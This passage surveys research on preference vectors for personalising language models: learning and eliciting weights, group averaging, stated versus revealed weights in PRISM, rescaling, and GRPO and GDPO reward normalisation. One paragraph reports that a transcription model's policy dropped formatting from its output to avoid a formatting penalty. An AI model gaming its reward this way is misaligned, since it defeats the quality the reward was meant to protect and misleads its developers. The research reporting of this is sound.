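The attributes themselves can also be learned from users' choices. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) have many users judge the same pairs of responses and arrange the judgments in a table with one row per user and one column per pair. They then look for a small number of shared reward components, and a set of weights for each user, that together reproduce the table. A user's score for a response is again a weighted sum, with components in place of attributes.

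For a new user, the components stay fixed and only the weights are unknown. The system shows the user 10 to 20 pairs of responses, choosing each pair because the current estimate is most uncertain there. It then finds the weights that make the user's choices most probable, with a penalty on extreme values. In one test, 15 pairs chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random pairs. The weights then guide the language model as it writes, so it doesn't need to be retrained.

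Shenfeld and colleagues tried this on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of it personalised with those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6). The study didn't compare answers fitted to the volunteer with answers fitted to someone else, so some of that gain could come from changes that most people would like.

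Users' own choices change the weights, so they have more say than in a survey where researchers set the balance afterwards. But they can only weight the components that exist. In the volunteer study, the components came from 84 simulated users, each with two traits from a list covering seven attributes, such as length, so a volunteer who cared about something else had no component for it.

The weights are also hard to interpret. Many combinations of components and weights reproduce the same table equally well, so a weight of 0.5 on the third component means nothing by itself. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name each component afterwards, based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it, which gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

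Few real users supply even 15 comparisons. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out that people in PRISM, a dataset of feedback from around the world, have 5.7 conversations on average. They criticise earlier methods for estimating each user separately and for producing one exact set of weights even when the evidence is sparse or contradictory. Their method represents each user as a range of plausible preferences, which narrows as the user makes more choices. It derives the user's weights from how close that range is to each of several preference styles learned from all users. On three benchmarks, it predicted users' choices better than the earlier methods did.

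### Predicting preferences nobody asked about

A person's preferences tend to be correlated. Someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too, so their answer to one question can help a system predict their answers to questions it never asks. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method based on this idea.

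CAPE first learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. It may then ask a new user five questions, each about one attribute. After every answer, it updates its estimate of the whole profile and picks the question that should reduce uncertainty most. It then predicts the user's preferences for the attributes it didn't ask about, and a language model writes a response to fit the predicted profile. As in PrefDisco, the profile includes each attribute's target level as well as its importance.

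In one published example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both about conversational tone. It then asks the first user, who strongly wants it, about humour, and the second, who strongly rejects it, about formal definitions. A language model trained with reinforcement learning to question users asked both the same five questions, and found one of the first user's three preferences and none of the second's.

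Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on simulated users from four PrefDisco datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. CAPE considered 15 attributes for each task, of which a user typically cared about two to four. PrefDisco's scale runs from a generic answer to one written with the user's full profile. CAPE reached 80.8 percent on average, and the model trained by reinforcement learning reached 68.5 percent.

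A simpler method, which asked no questions and assumed that every user had the average profile, beat reinforcement learning on three of the four datasets. It averaged 75.5 percent across the four, so CAPE's five questions added about 5 points. Choosing the questions well accounted for only part of that gain, since random questions did about as well if the system could ask six.

This method uses other people's preferences to help set a user's profile. With 15 attributes and five questions, at least ten of the profile's entries are predictions, and they are most likely to be wrong for someone with an unusual combination of tastes. Whoever assembles the population data therefore has considerable power over new users' profiles. Bose and colleagues excluded attributes that fewer than three users cared about, which makes statistical sense but removes rare concerns.

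The PrefDisco profiles are invented, so CAPE learned which preferences go together in language models' descriptions of people. The paper warns that learned correlations can carry social biases, and recommends telling users when a system has inferred their preferences and letting them correct the inferences.

### Weights invented for simulated users

Researchers who need many users for an experiment often make up the weights. PrefDisco leaves this to language models, but a grid of numbers is simpler. Dai, Feng and You (2025), in *PersonalizedRouter*, used one to test a router, a system that decides which of several language models should answer each question. Their score for a user is

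reward = α × performance − β × cost

where both quantities are rescaled to be comparable. The first of nine invented users has α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the next has 0.3 and 0.7, and so on up to a user with 1.0 and 0.0 who doesn't care about cost at all. A larger version with 1,000 users fills in the grid in steps of 0.001.

The researcher chooses these weights alone, because there are no real users to consult. An even grid treats every balance between performance and cost as equally common, within limits the researcher also picks. In this grid, every user puts a weight of at least 0.2 on performance. The main result, an average reward of 0.255 against 0.221 for the best rival, counts all nine users equally. If most real customers cared mainly about low cost, the relevant average could be quite different.

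One of the paper's experiments shows how much the choice of users can matter. Dai and colleagues trained the router without the first three users, who care most about cost in this part of the study, and gave it only a few examples of their choices at test time. The router's reward for new users was 0.070, compared with 0.101 for the best competing method. When the training data included the three users, the router's reward was 0.108.

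The router was also tested on 40 real people, who each picked their favourite among ten models' answers to 80 questions. It predicted the favourite 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 41.3 percent for the best rival and 10 percent for guessing. Its lead was much larger among 1,200 simulated users with written profiles, at 31.3 against 19.6 percent. Simulated users can show whether a system can adapt to different weights at all, but they are a poor guide to how much real people would gain.

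### How a group gets a vector

All of these methods can produce a vector for one person. A group also needs one if its members share a model or if a developer wants to report how well a model serves them. The most direct way to get one is to average the members' vectors. Suppose half of a group cares only about helpfulness, with the vector (1, 0), and half only about caution, with (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), which matches no member's vector.

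| Response | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) | Score for the mean (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| R2 | 5 | 9 | 7.0 |
| R3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.25 |

R2 wins under the mean vector, although it is the worst of the three responses for half of the group. The score of 7.0 is correct, because the weighted score is linear and 7.0 is the average of 5 and 9. But (0.5, 0.5) does not describe what people in this group want. A group in which everyone weighs the two attributes equally has the same mean vector, so the vector cannot be used to tell the two groups apart.

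Real averages can hide differences in the same way, as the nearly equal ratings in the psychotherapy survey did. Bose and colleagues point out that an answer written for the average user fails people who differ from that average. Their average profile still scored 75.5 percent, but a high mean over many users can include poor results for a few.

A developer can also sort people by a demographic label such as age, country or occupation, and average their vectors within each label. A new user then needs to answer only one question, or none if the developer already knows the label. But people with the same label can want different things. Suppose 70 percent of younger users have group A's vector (0.8, 0.2) and 30 percent have group B's (0.3, 0.7), and the proportions are reversed among older users.

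The mean vector is (0.65, 0.35) for younger users and (0.45, 0.55) for older ones. R1 scores higher for younger users, 7.25 to 6.4, and R2 scores higher for older users, 7.2 to 6.25. The age labels reflect a real difference, but 30 percent of each group still gets the response they like least.

Weights can also be based on a label instead of evidence about people's preferences. For a second set of simulated users, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 profiles, many of them defined by a job or an interest. The engineer prefers simple and direct answers, and the literature enthusiast prefers eloquent ones. Those preferences are GPT-4o's assumptions about engineers and readers. Whoever chooses the categories decides which differences between people the vectors can show.

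The remaining way is to group people who make similar choices, whatever their age or job. One version of CAPE does this with a mixture model, which assumes a fixed number of user types, each with its own typical preferences. The model learns the types from the population, and a new user's answers then raise or lower the probability that they belong to each type. In the age example, clustering could find groups A and B directly, and a user placed in the correct group would get their favourite response regardless of age.

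After picking R1 over R2, the new user from the earlier calculation has a 91 percent chance of belonging to group A. Averaging the two vectors by these probabilities gives about (0.75, 0.25), which again matches no one's actual priorities. As further choices make the user's group clearer, the average moves closer to that group's real vector. The developer also has to pick the number of types. With a single type, clustering gives the overall mean again, and with too few, people with unusual priorities are assigned to whichever type is nearest.

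## Whether stated weights match what people reward

Stated weights are the importance people give to attributes when asked. Revealed weights are the ones that best explain how the same people rate or choose responses. If the two disagree, a developer building a preference vector has to decide which represents the person's values.

### Importance ratings in PRISM

Comparing stated weights with what people reward requires both kinds of data from the same people, which PRISM provides. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Before seeing any responses, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how important various attributes of an AI model's responses were to them. Seven of these attributes came up again later in the study: factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity,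 covering several viewpoints, and reflecting the participant's own values.

Most participants then held about six conversations. In each one, up to four of 21 models answered the same opening message. The participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. After the conversation, the participant graded the top-rated answer on the seven attributes and rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

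Nearly everyone considered factuality, fluency and helpfulness important, with average ratings of 86 to 89. Opinions differed much more on whether a model should reflect the user's values (average 54, standard deviation 26). The importance ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to state preferences in the abstract, or may report what they think researchers want to hear. They also suggest that none of the models may have met people's standards, or that the conversations may never have raised the issue. For example, someone who cares about safety has little chance to show it when asking for recipes.

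### Three measures of the same attribute

The reasons people give are also self-reports, so their ratings provide a more direct test. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. They compared responses only when the same person had rated them for the same prompt, so generous raters and easy questions could not distort the results.

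Importance ratings in PRISM cluster near the top of the scale, as they did in the psychotherapy survey. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how far each rating was above or below the participant's own average. This shows each participant's relative priorities, except for the 33 people who gave all seven attributes the same rating.

The researchers then asked whether people who give an attribute higher priority also reward it more. To find out, they measured in three ways how much of each attribute a response had.

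A text proxy estimates an attribute with a simple calculation on the response's wording. For safety, it counts cautious phrases, such as advice to seek professional help. For factuality, it counts numbers and capitalised words, and for helpfulness, it measures how similar the response is to the prompt. A composite combines twelve text features, including length and formatting, weighted by how well they predict participants' own grades on the attribute. A profile describes the model that wrote the response rather than the text, using the average grade other participants gave that model's chosen responses on the attribute.

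| Measure of the attribute | Average extra reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Composite | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Profile of the model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The extra reward is how many more rating points a participant gives for a one-standard-deviation increase in the attribute if their priority for it is one standard deviation higher. When text proxies measured the attribute, people who prioritised it rewarded it no more than anyone else did. But they gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong on it.

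The difference between profiles and text proxies held up when Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the participants and rebuilt all three measures. The result for composites is less certain, because its resampling interval ran from −0.10 to 0.56. The researchers planned the test of text proxies in advance but added the three-way comparison later and call it exploratory.

Models with high grades on one attribute usually had high grades on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92. The result for profiles could therefore have come from a general preference for good models. To check this, Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the profile for a different attribute. The average effect fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs when they tested profiles alone. A smaller effect of 0.29 remained after they removed general quality.

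The match was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43). For reflecting the user's values, it was 0.17, indistinguishable from zero. This may be a result of the measure, since a profile averages how well a model reflected other people's values. Still, stated priorities were least informative about the attribute whose importance participants disagreed on most.

### Length as a hidden influence

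The survey didn't ask about length, but some participants asked for short or concise responses in a free-text box. Yet length had a stronger association with ratings than any other text feature. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the other features, the model and the order on screen. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, refusals and AI disclaimers subtracted 2.14, and cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05). Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven text proxies.

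The responses were short, with a median of 57 words, because Kirk and colleagues had told the models to write about 50. At that length, a few more sentences can easily add something useful, and people might react differently to a response of 1,000 words. The 5.56 points also measure only an association, so people may have been partly rewarding content that longer responses tend to include.

People may treat length as a sign of other qualities. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names in a response had almost no relation to how factual or informative they found it. A user who puts a high weight on factuality might therefore reward length without having thought about length at all.

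Participants' written comments revealed more about their length preferences than their importance ratings did. Chen and colleagues searched the comments using a set of rules and found that 7 percent of participants had asked for shorter responses at least once and 24 percent for longer or more detailed ones. An independent check suggested that the rules missed about four in five such requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

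People who asked for shorter responses in their other conversations rewarded length less, even when the analysis included only requests from earlier conversations. The estimate implies that someone who asked for this in all their other conversations would reward length about 6 points less than someone who never asked, enough to cancel out the average preference for longer responses. Few participants came close to asking that often. Once the model included these requests, relative priorities over the seven attributes added no detectable information about how much people rewarded length. Oddly, requests showed no clear relation to ratings in the same conversation.

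### Self-knowledge, measurement and context

A mismatch between stated and revealed weights could mean that people don't know what drives their judgments. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports that correlations between weights measured in different ways typically fall between 0.40 and 0.70. In the paper's four studies, people chose between hypothetical schools described by several attributes and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The average correlations between stated and revealed weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16 to 21 percent of decisions.

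Even if people knew their own weights perfectly, the correlation between stated and estimated weights would fall below 1, because estimating weights from a few choices adds noise. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always followed their stated weights, the average correlation was 0.79. The correlation for real participants was 0.52, so noise explains only part of the gap between their result and 1.

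*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films, each described in a table of nine attributes. The weights they stated correlated with the weights revealed by their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy described that person's weights less accurately than the person did.

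Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Only 40 percent of their participants did so, and the others used shortcuts. A preference vector can represent someone who decides based on a single attribute, by giving it all the weight, but not someone who notes which option is better on each attribute and ignores by how much.

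A chatbot's response doesn't come with a table of its attributes, and Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of less explicit attributes. PRISM's participants also had a harder task, because they stated their priorities before seeing any responses and so had to predict what would matter to them. The people choosing homes and schools only had to report on choices they had already made.

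People may also overstate how much particular attributes influence them. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), a study of how people think services should be allocated, respondents were generally good at identifying which attributes had influenced their choices, but they consistently claimed to rely on health issues more than their choices showed.

The reasons that PRISM participants gave for their choices closely matched how they perceived the chosen response. For example, someone who said they chose a response for its creativity usually rated it as creative. Measured features such as length had little relation to these reasons. Participants may know why they chose a response, but they gave both ratings together, after choosing, and may have made them consistent. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which researchers misled people into thinking they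 had picked a face they had actually rejected, and the people still explained why they found it more attractive.

Poor measurement explains more of Chen and colleagues' results. The count of cautious phrases was unrelated to how safe people thought a response was, so people who prioritise safety had no reason to reward those phrases, however well they knew themselves. The match with stated priorities was also closest for profiles, which use people's perceptions directly. But some of the difference may come from reliability, because profiles are less noisy, as they average many people's judgments, and the composites predicted individual perceptions poorly.

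What people reward also depends on the type of conversation. A one-standard-deviation increase in length raised scores by 1.68 more points in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, while refusals lowered scores less and relevance to the prompt had less effect. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length varied about as much between one person's conversations as between people. A single vector for all of a person's questions averages over those differences.

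The psychologist Amos Tversky observed that people give systematically different answers when asked about their preferences in ways that should be equivalent. This suggests that people partly construct their preferences when asked. If so, the slider and the ratings may each have produced a different set of weights, and there may be no single true vector to recover.

### Predicting the next choice

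Chen and colleagues tested whether knowing something about a person makes it easier to predict which response they will prefer. For each of 1,309 participants with at least four conversations, they predicted which of two responses the person had rated higher in a conversation left out of the training data. A pooled model, which applied the same weights to everyone, was right for 65.8 percent of pairs.

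Adding importance ratings changed prediction accuracy by between −0.23 and 0.02 percentage points, depending on how the researchers combined them with the other data. Weights inferred from the participant's other ratings reduced accuracy by 0.02 points, and demographic information and experience with AI reduced it by 0.55 points. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 points, or 13 more correct predictions in 10,000. Written requests about length and formatting produced this gain, as did a person's past taste for particular models. Only the interval for written requests excluded zero, and the researchers didn't correct it for the 12 comparisons they made.

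Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one that still used no information about individuals added 1.11 points. To show that a personalised system works, researchers should therefore compare it with a strong pooled model.

Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in how much they reward length, and these were large compared with the average effect, so the small gains don't mean that people want the same things. But a median of six conversations per person is too few to estimate one person's weights. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations in which people really differed by the estimated amount produced similarly low correlations.

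More informative data might help. PRISM's participants picked their own topics, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues selected comparisons for each user. PRISM-X, a later study that brought back 530 PRISM participants, also found only marginal gains from training on one person's data.

### What each kind of weight can be used for

A stated preference vector can help a developer compare models for a group, as long as the attribute scores reflect what people perceive. PRISM participants favoured models that others considered strong on the attributes the participants themselves prioritised. But the effect was under one point on a 100-point scale, and combining the priorities with the models' profiles didn't noticeably improve predictions of individual choices.

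The vector changes meaning if a grader measures something else under the same attribute name. If the caution score in the painkiller example only counted warning phrases, group B's weight of 0.7 would reward responses for adding those phrases, even if no one found the responses safer. The vector also can't show how long a response should be. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people directly about length and other visible features, then checking their answers against their later choices.

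Stated weights can still matter when they fail to predict ratings. A patient who says safety comes first is telling the developer how a system should treat them. If the patient later rates a longer but less careful response higher, they haven't necessarily changed their mind about safety.

Inferring weights from ratings doesn't require people to put their values into words, but it treats whatever sways a rater as something the rater values. Suppose R1 is the longest response about the two painkillers, and its length adds 3 points to a group B user's impression of it. For this user, R1 now scores 8.5 and R2 scores 7.8, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a 67 percent chance that they pick R1. If they do, a system that measures only helpfulness and caution would estimate, as in the earlier calculation, a 91 percent chance that the user belongs to group A, and would give them responses with fewer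 warnings because they liked a longer one.

Adding length to the list of attributes would fix this error, but the ratings still wouldn't show whether the user wants long responses or mistakes length for quality. Other influences on ratings raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are, and prefer responses that agree with them. Kirk and colleagues add that people may want things that are bad for them, such as models that seem human, despite evidence of harm.

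A developer can remove a known influence from the score, as ArmoRM does by adjusting for verbosity. But in PRISM, more people asked for longer or more detailed responses than for shorter ones, and a correction applied to everyone would disregard those requests as well as remove the bias. The developer can't tell from the ratings which influences to remove, and so has to decide which ones count as values.

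## How scales and trade-offs change what a weight does

How much an attribute affects a ranking depends on both its weight in the preference vector and how much the responses differ on it. If all three responses about the painkillers had a caution score of 6, caution would add the same amount to every total. The ranking would then depend only on helpfulness, even for a user with a weight of 0.9 on caution.

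An attribute's influence on a ranking is roughly its weight times its spread, meaning how much its scores vary across the responses. A user with the vector (0.55, 0.45) weights helpfulness slightly more than caution. In the example, helpfulness ranges from 5 to 9, so it can move the total by 0.55 × 4 = 2.20 points. Caution ranges from 4 to 9, so it can move the total by 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 points. R2 therefore beats R1 by 6.80 to 6.75, despite the larger weight on helpfulness.

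That result is right if the user meant that one point of helpfulness is worth slightly more than one point of caution. But the user may have meant that the difference between the most and least helpful answers matters slightly more than the difference between the most and least cautious ones, in which case the result is wrong. A rating on an importance slider like the one in PRISM could have either meaning.

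### Rescaling the attributes

Developers often rescale each attribute before adding the weighted scores, so that an attribute with a wide scale doesn't dominate the total. Min-max rescaling subtracts the lowest score in the pool of responses and divides by the range, which gives the worst response 0 and the best 1. Standard scores subtract the pool's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average.

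| Scores used, with weights (0.55, 0.45) | R1 | R2 | R3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 6.75 | 6.80 | 6.28 | R2 |
| Min-max over the three responses | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.39 | R1 |
| Standard scores over the three responses | 0.21 | −0.03 | −0.18 | R1 |
| Min-max after adding a poor fourth response | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 | R2 |

Rescaling has the same effect as changing the weights. Min-max scaling divides helpfulness by 4 and caution by 5, so a developer would get the same ranking by applying the vector (0.60, 0.40) to the raw scores. In this example, rescaling changes the favourite only for users whose weight on helpfulness lies between 0.50 and 0.56, so Groups A and B keep theirs.

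Min-max scaling treats the step from worst to best as the same gain in value on every attribute, and a single extreme response can set the range. Standard scores treat a difference of one standard deviation as the same gain instead. But the spread of a pool only shows how the responses differ, and users may care a lot about an attribute on which the responses happen to be similar. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rescale 15 attributes to between 0 and 1 in *STAGE*, a method for training on many preferences, and warn that a common numeric range doesn't make scores comparable in meaning.

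Both methods also make the result depend on which responses are in the pool. Suppose someone adds R4, a useless answer with helpfulness 1 and caution 4. R4 can't win, but it doubles the range of helpfulness from 4 to 8, which halves the value of each helpfulness point. As the last row of the table shows, R2 then beats R1 again, even though their raw scores haven't changed. Standard scores produce the same reversal.

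A developer can avoid this by using fixed endpoints, such as the 0 and 10 of the grading scale, or by calculating the range once on a reference set. The ranking of two responses no longer depends on a third. But fixed endpoints don't equalise influence, and a developer who wants a weight to refer to a particular difference has to tell users which one.

### Rankings under other weights

Public leaderboards combine scores in the same way. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark of story-based generation in text, images and speech, averages seven components and notes that equal weights don't give them equal influence. Its designers re-ranked 32 systems under 18 alternatives, including min-max rescaling and standard scores. Every new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.905 with the original, but when they kept only the automatic metrics, one system rose from 15th place to first.

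A larger change occurred in an audit of simulated survey respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models answer a questionnaire in the role of real Lithuanian employees. They scored each model on how well its answers reproduced five statistical properties of the employees' answers, with these default weights:

- 0.25 for the distribution of answers
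- 0.25 for correlations between questions
- 0.20 for reliability, or how consistently the questions on one scale measure the same thing
- 0.20 for mediation, which checks a chain from attitudes through engagement to work performance
- 0.10 for differences between demographic groups

Equal weights produced nearly the same ranking as the default weights, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 means an identical order). Counting only correlations and reliability, with a weight of 0.5 each, lowered the rank correlation to 0.50.

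The spread of the scores helps explain the difference. Reliability and mediation have the same default weight, but the models' reliability scores lie between 0.92 and 0.98, while their mediation scores run from 0 to almost 1. Mediation can therefore move a model's total by about 0.20, and reliability by only about 0.01. GLM 5.2 has a mediation score of 0 and ranks 32nd with the default weights. Removing mediation, distribution and demographic differences from the total moves it to about sixth.

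Changing the weights changes only some of the paper's conclusions. A simple statistical model fitted to all the employees beat every language model under each weighting. The same kind of model fitted only to other employees was about level with the best language model under the default weights, but clearly behind it under weights that favoured mediation and demographic differences.

Other rankings hardly change when the weights do. In *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how models use tools for financial tasks, the top three stayed the same when the designers dropped any one of nine metrics, rebalanced them or took the median. *HandWorldBench* (2026), which compares models that simulate hand movements, varied each of six category weights between 1/12 and 1/4, and 47 of 55 pairs of models always kept the same order. Both tests made only moderate changes, and wider ones can matter more. *BenchScope*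 (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for six language model benchmarks, and its measure of ranking fragility was 12 percent when the weights stayed close to equal but 63 percent when they varied widely. A published ranking is therefore least reliable for users with strong priorities.

### Standardising rewards in training

In training, the pool is the responses the policy has just generated. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy generates several responses to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

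With several attributes, developers usually add up the weighted rewards first, then standardise the total. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effective weight of each attribute is then its chosen weight times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. For the three painkiller responses, the standard deviations are 1.65 for helpfulness and 2.05 for caution. Before that division, the vector (0.55, 0.45) becomes 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.92 for caution, so caution again has slightly more influence. Raising one weight also changes the standard deviation of the total, and with it the effective weight of every other attribute.

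Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *GDPO* that adding rewards before normalizing them also discards information. Suppose the policy writes two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns a single reward and the other earns none, their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. The advantages are the same if the first response earns both rewards, even though it is now better in two ways.

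Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight and then adds the results. In the example, earning one reward now gives 0.71 and earning both gives 1.41. A final step rescales the totals across all questions in the batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO can't always distinguish between responses that earn different rewards. If two responses earn only reward A and a third earns only reward B, the two standardised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and all three advantages are still zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO does distinguish between the responses in this case.

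In software tool-use tests averaged over five runs, a small model trained with GDPO reached 32.8 percent accuracy and used the correct format in 80.7 percent of cases, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO. GDPO also did better on most, but not all, comparisons in mathematics and programming.

Better training results don't show that GDPO follows the chosen weights more faithfully. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that training on a standardised total can't distinguish between responses with the same weighted sum. That is the correct behaviour if the user is indifferent between those responses. With a weight of 5/9 on helpfulness, R1 and R2 have equal scores, but GDPO would favour R1 because caution varies more in this group and so loses more of its weight.

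Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, state the general rule that, on each question, GDPO in effect divides an attribute's weight by that attribute's standard deviation among the responses. If the policy's answers to one question differ by only a tenth of a point in caution, those differences count as much as large ones do on other questions. An attribute that doesn't vary among the responses contributes nothing. For yes-or-no rewards with four responses per question, any nonzero standard deviation is 0.50 or 0.58, so the problem mainly affects finer scales.

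A weight's effect also depends on when the developer applies it. *RVPO* (2026) describes medical rubrics in which an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3. If a developer multiplies yes-or-no grades by these weights and then standardises each criterion, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weights, and both criteria count equally. Applying the weights after standardising keeps the difference. In one exploratory run, this gave a slightly better final score than standard RVPO but a lower peak, so the study doesn't settle which order trains better.

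The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-transcription model for which neither raw nor standardised rewards worked. The model was trained on separate rewards for text, tables, charts and formatting. In one run with weighted raw rewards, formatting became the largest influence within ten steps, the influence of tables halved and table quality fell. Standardising each reward gave penalties that are zero when nothing is wrong as much influence as the qualities they were meant to protect. The policy then removed formatting from its output to avoid the formatting penalty. The developers returned to hand-tuned weights and reduced the weight of any reward on which the responses no longer differed.

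### Correlated rewards

Standardising doesn't remove double counting. When two rewards tend to rise and fall together, the variation they share enters the total twice, as with the copied attributes in the earlier example. Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction that removes the correlation between rewards before applying the weights.

The correction can turn a positive weight into a negative one. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, training starts to lower the second reward when their correlation exceeds

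2ab / (a² + b²)

With group A's weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the method would penalise caution if its correlation with helpfulness were above 0.32 / 0.68, or about 0.47, even though the group gives caution a positive weight. In a mathematics experiment with weights of 1.0 and 0.3 and two nearly identical rewards, the average reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

The method achieved training rewards nearly 4 percent higher than GDPO's on tool use with three or four rewards, but accuracy on new problems didn't improve. Whether shared variation is an error depends on what the weights mean. If they refer to the raw rewards, a developer should not correct for the correlation.

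### When an attribute gets worse as the score rises

A positive weight doesn't guarantee that training improves an attribute. If the three painkiller responses start out equally likely and a developer trains the policy on group A's scores with β = 1, R1 appears about 76 percent of the time after training, as calculated earlier. The average weighted score rises from 6.73 to 7.57, and average helpfulness rises from 6.83 to 8.28. Average caution falls from 6.33 to 4.73, even though group A gives it a weight of 0.2.

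Lu and Jiang (2026) show in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that a small training step improves an attribute if responses with higher total scores also tend to score higher on that attribute, and worsens it if they tend to score lower. In the example, R1 has the highest total and the lowest caution score, so caution falls.

That trade is consistent with Group A's weights. Lu and Jiang also found losses that are harder to justify, where training kept improving the easiest goals while a harder one got worse. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on mathematics with a weighted sum of accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Accuracy rose to 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, while the other two improved. Training on accuracy alone ended with an accuracy of 0.54, so most of the fall came from training on the three together. In a programming task, the share of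 programs that passed their tests fell from 0.57 to 0.42 as the programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens (short pieces of text). In a third task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and became more faithful to the original text but covered much less of it.

The result depends heavily on the model. Across three small models and ten training methods, 19 of 30 mathematics runs showed this kind of interference, 18 of them on the two older Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most methods improved all three goals. The rule about small steps also fails to predict some declines. Accuracy in mathematics and coverage in summaries both fell, although they were almost never negatively related to the total score on the training prompts.

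Liu and colleagues found a similar loss. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model solved 63.7 percent of problems from AIME, a difficult competition, but exceeded the limit on 71.3 percent. Training with GDPO cut the share over the limit to 0.1 percent, but accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. With GRPO, accuracy fell to 54.6 percent.

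Changing the weights may not help when one goal is much easier than the other. In a related experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of AIME answers over the length limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25. The model had learned early in training to keep its answers short, and a moderate change in the weight didn't alter that.

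Several methods adjust the weights during training instead. Lu and Jiang's method raises the weight of a goal when that goal becomes too weakly related to the updates. In their mathematics experiment, it raised accuracy's share of the total weight to 74 percent and the final accuracy score from 0.36 to 0.44, but conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight towards whatever is improving most reliably, and its models averaged about 1.5 points more across seven benchmarks than models trained with fixed equal weights. *STAGE* gives more weight to whatever currently scores lowest. These rules can shift weight in opposite directions, and the final weights under each reflect what was easy or hard for the model to learn. If the starting weights came from users, the developer has replaced the users' priorities with a rule for efficient training.

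### Compensation

Even with the right scales and successful training, a weighted sum lets enough of one attribute make up for any lack of another. Decision analysts call this compensation. For group A, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for four lost points of caution, because the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. An answer about the painkillers with helpfulness 9 and caution 0 would score 7.2 for this group, above R2's 5.8, even if it left out a dangerous interaction.

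Compensation can be reasonable, as when a user gladly accepts slightly more jargon in return for a much clearer answer. Compensation works poorly when an attribute describes a requirement, as safety did for the psychotherapy researchers, or when one attribute is worthless without another, as in MacCrimmon's example of a powerful missile that misses its target.

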